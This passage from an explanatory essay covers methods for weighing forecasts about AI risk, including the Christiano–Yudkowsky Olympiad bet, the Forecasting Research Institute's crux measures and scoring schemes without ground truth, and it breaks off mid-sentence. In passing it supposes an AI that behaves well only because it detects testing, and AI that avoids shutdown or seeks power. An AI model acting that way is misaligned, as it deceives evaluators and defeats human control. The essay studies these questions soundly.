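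The weak point is the even chance, which is a guess because a hypothesis of "something else" makes no definite predictions. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, use a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When somebody proposes a new theory, the paper's method takes its share from the catch-all and keeps the ratios among the old theories the same. For example, a judge might give 8 of the catch-all's 20 per cent to a new school that expects slow progress in AI but poor control of it, and leave the other two schools at 40 each.

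Bayesians can usually prove that enough data will lead to the true hypothesis if it is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme lacks this guarantee, and offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of it. A judge should in any case be wary of schools that appear after a surprise, since anyone can design an account to fit what has just happened.

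### An invented example

Suppose two schools start with equal credence. The first expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically, and the second expects slow change. Each school states in advance a probability for each of four observations, and all four then occur.

| Observation | First school | Second school | Bayes factor | Credence in first school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model gets top marks in a hard exam | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
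| Auditors find that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Most law firms still draft contracts much as before | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 57% |
| Auditors find the same doubling at a second company | 50% | 25% | 2 | 73% |

The exam result changes nothing because both schools expected it, though it may get the most newspaper attention. The law firm result favours the second school, even though the first considered it as likely as not. Multiplying the four factors gives 1 × 2 × 0.67 × 2, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is a credence of 73 per cent.

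However, the two audits are not independent, because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and draw on the same papers. As with the revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic, the judge needs each school's probability for the fourth observation given the second. Suppose the schools answer 65 and 50 per cent. The factor for the fourth observation then falls from 2 to 1.3, the product falls to about 1.7, and the final credence is 63 per cent instead of 73.

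If the second audit had only repeated the first one's data, both schools would have given its result a probability of nearly 100 per cent, and the factor would have been about 1. Much apparent evidence about AI repeats earlier evidence in this way, such as ten newspaper articles about one company's announcement.

The result also depends on the starting credence. Someone who began with 10 per cent on the first school would end at 16 per cent after allowing for the overlap. All these figures assume that one of the two schools is right. Anyone who gives some credence to the catch-all has to estimate how likely the four observations were under that too.

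### A real one: the Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff, the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. Christiano expects it to be gradual enough to transform the economy along the way, while Yudkowsky expects it to be more abrupt. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their views would lead to different forecasts, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a contest for secondary-school students with six very hard problems, and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold.

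*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than 8 per cent to an AI built before the contest winning gold between 2022 and 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Under Christiano's scoring, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

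On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reports that the model worked without tools or internet access in two sessions of four and a half hours. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that their system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and earned 35 points out of 42, and that the Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions. Christiano conceded. Like him, most forecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought this result unlikely.

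Christiano's other forecast held up. He had given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and Willison notes that both companies' systems failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest. The previous year a Google DeepMind system did solve problem 6, though it took far longer than the contest allows. But under the rule Christiano had written in advance, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the system failed problem 3. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for the hardest problem, so neither scores anything for it.

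Even one bit may be too much, because the two forecasts had slightly different deadlines. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, Christiano said he would have given about 10 per cent if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. Yudkowsky gave 16 per cent, so the factor would be 1.6. Christiano had also started at 4 per cent and doubled it within a week, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds and without seeing any progress in AI. He concluded that his first figure was "not really about AI forecasting". But he conceded that AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he hadn't only misjudged the contest.

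A commenter on Christiano's post objected that observers shouldn't double their odds on Yudkowsky because of one question that neither man had studied carefully, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, but people want to know which account of AI is right. As a rough estimate, suppose there is only an even chance that the forecasts reflected the two accounts of takeoff, and that otherwise both accounts would have implied 12 per cent. The result then had a probability of 14 per cent under Yudkowsky's account and 10 per cent under Christiano's, which is a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. The commenter's 1.05 seems too low, because it would require the forecasts to have had very little to do with the accounts, and the two men had searched for a question that would separate them.

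In the post, Christiano also wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his credence in a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. These changes would multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2. His credence before the result should equal the average of his possible credences after it, weighted by the probability of each result. With an 8 per cent chance of gold, his credence in a hard takeoff should therefore have fallen from 30 to 28.3 per cent if no AI won, and his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 23.7 per cent.

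Neither figure in the plan is a probability of catastrophe. The result slightly supports Yudkowsky's view of how AI will advance, but it isn't direct evidence about whether a superintelligence would have dangerous goals or whether people could control it.

### Update only the claims the evidence touches

To find out what the Olympiad result does to an estimate of risk, we have to split the estimate into its parts. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent after an abrupt takeoff and 10 per cent after a gradual one, and gives an abrupt takeoff a 30 per cent chance. Their overall estimate is

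0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 16 per cent.

If they now raise the chance of an abrupt takeoff to 50 per cent, as Christiano planned to, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 20 per cent. A factor of 2.3 on takeoff speed has become a factor of about 1.3 on risk. Someone who thinks both kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous wouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

This procedure is called Jeffrey conditionalization, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a gambler who believes that a horse called Mudrunner excels on muddy courses. Dark clouds make the gambler more confident that the course will be muddy, and therefore that Mudrunner will win. But they don't change the gambler's opinion of how well the horse runs in mud.

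The same idea works for a chain of claims. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2100 a 60 per cent chance, a 30 per cent chance that it would have dangerous goals, and a 50 per cent chance that human control would fail if it did. Their estimate of the risk is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9 per cent. An impressive mathematical proof that triples the odds of superintelligence raises its chance to 82 per cent and the total risk to about 12 per cent. However many such proofs appear, the total cannot pass 15 per cent, which is what it would be if superintelligence were certain. Evidence about control can move the total much further. If tests of safeguards halve the odds that control would fail, the chance of failure drops to 33 per cent and the total risk to 6 per cent.

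This explains how two people can watch the same breakthroughs for years and still disagree widely about the risk. If a sceptic already expects superintelligence and doubts only that people would lose control of it, seeing AI solve another mathematics problem gives them almost no reason to change their mind.

Splitting an estimate can also mislead. A long chain tends to produce a small number, especially if its author has left out other routes to the same disaster. A piece of evidence may also affect more links than it first appears to. The encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's example of a jelly bean that looks red. Anyone who sees it becomes more confident that it is red, but should become less confident on learning that the lighting is tricky. Jeffrey's rule can't produce that second change, because it holds fixed the link between lighting and colour, which seeing the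 bean has altered. The same problem arises for a judge who lowers the risk of losing control because a model behaved well in tests, then learns that the model could detect that it was being tested. The judge has to recalculate the earlier update, because the new fact changes how strongly the good behaviour counts as evidence.

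## Find early questions on which the schools differ

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger dispute. For AI risk, a useful crux has to be answered within a few years, while people can still act on the answer. We can look for one by splitting an estimate of risk into parts, such as the speed of progress and the chance of losing control. Many questions that sound important turn out to change nobody's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two measures of how good a crux is likely to be, and has tried them on people who disagree about AI.

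### Two measures of a crux

Let U be the larger question, such as whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be a possible crux. The value of information measures how far one person can expect the answer to C to move their view of U. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define it as

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)).

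D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the improvement in expected log score from reporting p instead of q when p is correct. The value of information is therefore how much better a person expects to score on U after learning C. It is zero if neither answer would change their view, and small if the only answer that would change it is very unlikely.

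A person who is already nearly certain about U can't expect to learn much about it from any question. To compare people fairly, the institute divides the result by the value of learning U itself, which is −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)), and reports it as a percentage of this maximum.

The value of discrimination measures how far the answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their credences in U are a and b, their disagreement is

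G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a).

This adds what the first person would gain by adopting the second's view, if the second is right, to what the second would gain in the opposite case. Then

value of discrimination = G now − [w × G after "yes" + (1 − w) × G after "no"].

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. Its odds are the geometric mean of theirs, which is the square root of the product of their odds. A positive result means that the two people should disagree less once C resolves, and a negative result means they should disagree more.

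Here is an invented example.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 30% | 20% | 30% | 15.7% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.067% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 19.9 | 29.4 | 15.6 |

If the chance of "yes" is 20 per cent, halfway between their two forecasts, the expected gap is 0.2 × 29.4 + 0.8 × 15.6, or 18.4 points, about 7 per cent narrower than the present gap. The institute's formula gives a reduction of 11 per cent because it uses logarithms and a compromise probability of 18 per cent. The value of information is 2.5 per cent of the maximum for the concerned person and 6.6 per cent for the sceptic. A "yes" would multiply the sceptic's estimate by five, even though these numbers look small.

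Each person expects nearly all the narrowing of the gap to come from a change in the other's credence. The concerned person's credence today is the average of the credences they might hold later, so they expect the gap to shrink by only about half a per cent. The sceptic thinks "no" is more likely than the concerned person does, and so expects the concerned person's credence to fall and the gap to shrink by 14 per cent.

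So if both people gave "yes" the same probability, neither could expect the gap to shrink. Each person's average credence after the answer would equal their credence now, so the average difference between them would also stay the same. One answer might narrow the gap, but the other would widen it enough to at least cancel this out on average. The same is true of the institute's log measure. A crux can bring two people closer on average only if they give different probabilities to its answer.

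### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. It published a report in 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions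 meant to take ten minutes each to forecast and four meant to take about an hour each.

The discussion changed few minds. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without the discussion.

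The project tested four explanations for the disagreement.

The first explanation was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Against this, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in roughly the other side's terms, which is an easier version of Caplan's ideological Turing test. However, a reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems fairer.

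The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little of the disagreement, because the answer to any single question would remove only about 5 to 10 per cent of it. Several surprising answers together might remove more, but nobody gave forecasts for that case.

The third explanation, different expectations about the longer term, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88 per cent for the concerned group and 90 per cent for the sceptics). But the median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a fair chance that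 society would choose not to deploy such systems widely.

The fourth was that the groups differed in their whole approach to the future. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and the concerned group distrusted base rates for something so new. Another reader suggested that this difference might come from the positions they were defending rather than from temperament, since people who predict a break with the past need a theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. This is plausible, and the project's results can't rule it out, because the same people didn't answer questions on a subject where their roles would be reversed.

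### Which questions mattered to each side

The table gives the groups' median forecasts for some of the questions, all of which resolve by about 2030. For comparison, the median risk estimates at the start were 25 per cent and 0.10 per cent.

| Question | Chance of "yes", concerned | Chance of "yes", sceptics | Risk after "yes", concerned | Risk after "yes", sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
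| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
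| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find such abilities in a leading model by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.20 per cent and would move to 0.22 after a "yes" or 0.196 after a "no". The concerned participant put it at 22.9 per cent and would move to 30.5 or 19.4. Their disagreement is expected to shrink by 5.35 per cent on the log measure, or by 4.6 per cent on plain subtraction, from 22.7 points to 21.7.

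A "yes" on this crux would move the two participants further apart in percentage points. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant becomes less worried.

The groups' most informative questions barely overlapped. For the sceptics, the most informative was whether other superforecasters would become worried, followed by whether a technology capable of causing human extinction was likely to exist by 2100. For the concerned group, the most informative questions were about the views of alignment researchers, a war between major powers, the METR question and a solution to alignment. Each side would take a change of mind among people it trusts as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But the median sceptic would not change their view if alignment researchers became less worried. The question of whether those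 researchers will become less worried would therefore widen the gap by an expected 10 per cent. The likely answer is "no", which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that such mismatches arise because people build their pictures of the world from different basic concepts. One person may think of "institutional competence" as a single thing, so that two questions about it are nearly redundant, while another sees the questions as separate and needs both answers. The essay recommends that opponents forecast on each other's sets of questions before they argue about the larger question.

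Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. They included questions about American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI before release, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic review articles. Most participants did not think 4 per cent growth would be very surprising or have much to do with catastrophe. The mathematics question was nearly as weak, since the participants' own forecasts implied that a "yes" would barely change their disagreement.

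The question about much faster economic growth failed as a crux for a different reason. The two groups' forecasts differed widely enough, with the median concerned participant giving a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic giving 2 per cent. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

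### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent.

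The two groups disagreed about timing. The concerned group put the chance before 2100 at 35 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 7.6 per cent. For 2200 to 3023, the concerned group put it at 1 per cent and the sceptics at 20 per cent.

Part of this agreement comes from the wider definition. The groups' final estimates of the risk by 2100 differed by a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five for the wider set of harms. Newspapers that call the sceptics unworried are therefore misreading them, and several sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high. But nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over a thousand years, so the agreement is better evidence of what the two groups believe than of what will happen.

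### How far to trust the result

The size of the gap resulted from how Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants. They selected sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10 per cent. People with views in between took no part. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments, so the selection may have favoured people who don't change their minds easily.

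The design was also lopsided because the organisers gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, but gave the concerned group no equivalent course in base rates. The study is therefore a better test of whether exposure to the case for concern shifts sceptics' views than of the reverse.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for the project. Its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, and a panel of its researchers was to decide whether AI had caused a given catastrophe. There is no sign that this biased the forecasts. The main result was that arguing changed the forecasts little, which isn't obviously what a funder worried about AI would have wanted. Still, a different funder might have recommended different people to represent the concerned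 view.

With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of questions could be luck. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their participants, the concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most others was unstable.

The conditional forecasts may be the weakest part. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than their starting estimate. The concerned participants also didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI, one from 60 to 30 per cent. People are evidently poor at predicting how they will react to news, so a measured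 value of information is only a rough guide.

### Conditional trees

The institute's second study was about how to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10 per cent likely by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly change their estimate. They then imagined that this event had happened and named another for a later date. The result is a tree of events, each of which raises or lowers the chance of those after it.

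The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would affect their estimate of the risk of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

| Question from the interviews | Share of maximum value | Popular question | Share of maximum value |
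|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away basic rights from many people in a country, by 2030 | 3.55% | A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | Human-machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
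| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. The second question in the table is a good example of precision. It resolves "yes" if any of several things happens, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

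The comparison shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its usefulness. The question about human-machine parity, for example, was almost no help to these superforecasters in judging the risk. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, though, because their users mostly choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to predict extinction.

A yes to the best question would be informative but late, because AI would already have killed large numbers of people and governments would have failed to respond. Someone writing a question can always make it score well by describing an early stage of the catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum essay would exclude any crux whose criteria overlap with those of the larger question, and a judge should be almost as wary of near overlaps.

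McCaslin and colleagues had only eight people rate the questions. These raters were relatively sceptical, and some spent less than a minute on each forecast. They gave most weight to concrete harms, while the experts, who were mostly more worried, also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. The method was also expensive. In August 2024 the institute opened four of the most informative questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where people can forecast the chance of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't.

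### Two teams that couldn't find a disagreement

Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams met at a workshop in July 2025 and could not find any strongly held disagreement about the near term. The joint essay that Asterisk published that November lists eleven points of agreement. The table shows the five that are about what will happen, with the fourth split into two rows. In the essay, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

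| Shared expectation | Date | What still divides the teams |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a normal technology until strong AGI exists | None | How soon strong AGI will exist |
| The world would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI soon | Within ten years | Whether a laboratory could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | How well test scores predict useful work |
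| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Whether such flaws last five to ten years or much longer |
| Strong AGI probably hasn't arrived, people still do most jobs, and AI can't discover new science independently | Early 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors' medians for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035, while the others don't expect it soon |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | None | Whether something far more important follows quickly |

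The other six points are about the present and policy, and have no dates: alignment is unsolved; today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres; companies should be open about safety and accept independent audits; governments need more technical expertise; the spread of AI through the economy is generally good; and a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself out of public view, would be dangerous.

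If both teams give an event the same probability, its Bayes factor between them is 1, however dramatic the event is. As the invented example showed, they also can't expect such an event to bring them closer together. If both teams expect an outcome that doesn't happen, both become less credible relative to the catch-all hypothesis that neither is right.

However, two people can agree that something "probably" won't happen and still give it very different probabilities. The *AI 2027* team say they agree "only barely" that strong AGI won't arrive before 2029. Suppose they give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving before then, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 2 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the Bayes factor favours Narayanan and Kapoor by 98/75, or about 1.3. If it does, the Bayes factor favours the *AI 2027* team by 12.5. The workshop participants looked for strongly held disagreements, and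 they might have found more if they had compared probabilities instead.

### What can still separate the schools

A judge can ask what each school expects to follow from an event that both think likely. To take invented figures, suppose both schools give a 60 per cent chance that AI will do nearly all the coding at a leading company by 2028. If it does, the *AI 2027* team might give a 70 per cent chance that research there will double in speed within a year, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that a lack of real-world data could hold it back, might give 15 per cent. The Bayes factor would then be 4.7 in favour of the *AI 2027* team if research doubled in speed and 2.8 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor if it didn't. The question would be informative whatever the answer, as long as AI does take over the coding. A reader of the Asterisk essay proposed a subtler condition, in which AI automates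 60 to 70 per cent of research tasks but people still have to supply the creative ideas. The reader asked the *AI 2027* team whether that would be enough for the rapid acceleration they expect.

Questions about rare events can also help to judge between the schools. In the 2023 project, the concerned group gave a 25 per cent chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities described above, and the sceptics gave 1 per cent. Finding them would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, while not finding them would favour the sceptics' by only 1.3 to 1. The concerned group also gave a 15 per cent chance, and the sceptics 2 per cent, that the computing power needed for the best performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Such a fall would favour the concerned group's forecast by 7.5 to 1.

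People may notice the rare signs that appear and forget the rest. If a school names thirty independent signs and its rival gives each a 2 per cent chance, the rival should still put the chance of at least one appearing at 45 per cent. The judge has to list every sign beforehand and also count those that never appear.

Some disagreements between the schools can be studied now. The two teams already disagree, for example, about how far benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. Researchers could give a company's engineers real tasks, let a random half of them use AI, and compare the results. If each team wrote down the result it expected beforehand, the study would test their forecasts within months. In their joint essay, the two teams say they are jointly developing measures that would show which of their two futures is approaching.

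### A checklist for a good crux

1. The question resolves early enough to affect a decision, under written rules and with a referee whom both schools accept. The referees for the question about a solution to alignment were to be experts chosen by the concerned side, and a "yes" would not have moved the median sceptic.
2. The schools have given numerical probabilities, and the numbers differ. Agreement or disagreement in words isn't enough.
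3. Each school has said in advance how either answer would change its view of the larger question, and the schools agree on the direction. Rapid economic growth fails this test.
4. The wording excludes trivial cases. If the question is whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried forecaster may imagine a system defying a government, and a sceptic may imagine a technicality.
5. The event isn't merely an early stage of the catastrophe, or a change in what one side's favourite experts believe.
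6. The forecasters have spent more than ten minutes on it, and their conditional estimates are consistent with their present one.
7. The answer would add something to what the other cruxes on the list will show.

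## Assess forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Good early questions can narrow the dispute, but they can't be used to score the central forecast, such as the chance of extinction by 2100. Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters expect to collect the reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt and gets no pay if it does. That person earns the most by answering zero, whatever they believe. Extinction creates the same incentive for everyone. Researchers have therefore proposed comparing forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome, or having money change hands before the event.

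### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with good records, splitting them into separate groups, and paying each forecaster for being close to another group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict that group's median by doing the same.

The difficulty is that forecasters can win the prize with any answer, as long as they all give the same one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would win if they all said zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her answer.

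Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Large teams wouldn't help with an AI company's confidential test results, so an employee who had seen alarming ones would still earn more by forecasting as if they didn't exist.

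In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve that month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. The first competed for prizes based on actual results, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery. The groups' median errors, in that order, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 on a standardised scale where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring by results, and both beat the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by results on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. But that measure penalises wide ranges even when people really are that uncertain, so the difference is hard to interpret.

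Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves. The superforecasters were also competing on actual results. Two equally skilled groups might behave differently if they had only each other to predict.

The second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from Covid-19. Although the teams did not communicate, they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their pooled forecast of total deaths that year, assuming no sudden change of policy, was 280,000, but the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The ranking may still have been right, but these errors show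 that skilled forecasters using this method can be wrong as a group.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extreme risks, in which each group is scored on how well it predicts another group's forecast. The result would depend on who was in the groups. If the sceptics from the 2023 adversarial collaboration were divided into two teams, each could predict the other's forecast of 0.12 per cent and score almost perfectly. Two teams of concerned participants could do the same with 20 per cent. If the sceptics and the concerned participants had to predict each other's forecasts, the sceptics would score best by answering 20 per cent and the concerned participants by answering 0.12 per cent. Neither arrangement would show which figure is right.

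Asking each side to predict the other's forecasts is still useful, because it is a numerical version of Caplan's ideological Turing test. Karger and colleagues mention a similar proposal, which sorted American views of China into four schools and suggested that the best forecasters would be the people who could predict what each school would say.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions about private opinions. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

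log₂(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* why this scoring method should reward honesty. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

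Suppose 100 employees of AI companies are asked whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5 per cent, and 40 say yes. Those 40 expect 50 per cent of the group to say yes, and the other 60 expect 20 per cent. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.5⁰·⁴ × 0.2⁰·⁶, or about 29 per cent, so "yes" scores log₂(40/29), or about 0.47.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
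| Expected by someone who believes "yes" | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Expected by someone who believes "no" | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Actual result | 0.47 | −0.14 |

Everyone expects to score higher by answering honestly. The employees who said no still lose points, but only because "yes" was more common than the group predicted, so their scores don't measure whether they were wrong about extinction.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, updates them in the same way, belongs to a large group and expects the others to be honest. Members of rival schools don't start from the same beliefs. Weaver and Prelec doubt that the assumptions hold in real surveys, but they found the method can work anyway. They showed people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Even when people could earn 10 cents for each item they claimed to know, they claimed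 fewer invented ones if honesty also affected their pay. In another experiment, people asked to imagine donating part of their earnings said they would give 77 per cent. The figure was 47 per cent under the truth serum, close to the 44 per cent people gave when the donation was real.

Lehmann objects that researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximise their reward without explaining the scoring. Participants may therefore answer honestly because of that promise, regardless of the scoring formula. People who understand such a system can learn to exploit it. In a 2014 experiment with a related method, players who met repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

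A variant called choice-matching adds questions that resolve in the near term. It would pay each forecaster partly for how accurately everyone who gave the same answer about extinction predicted those near-term results. A sceptic who pretended to be worried would then be paid partly on forecasts that the sceptic distrusts. This works only if people who disagree about extinction also disagree about the near term, and the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams struggled to find such disagreements.

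### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs to know the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market has a small chance of closing, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If the last forecast is c, someone who moved the market from a to b receives

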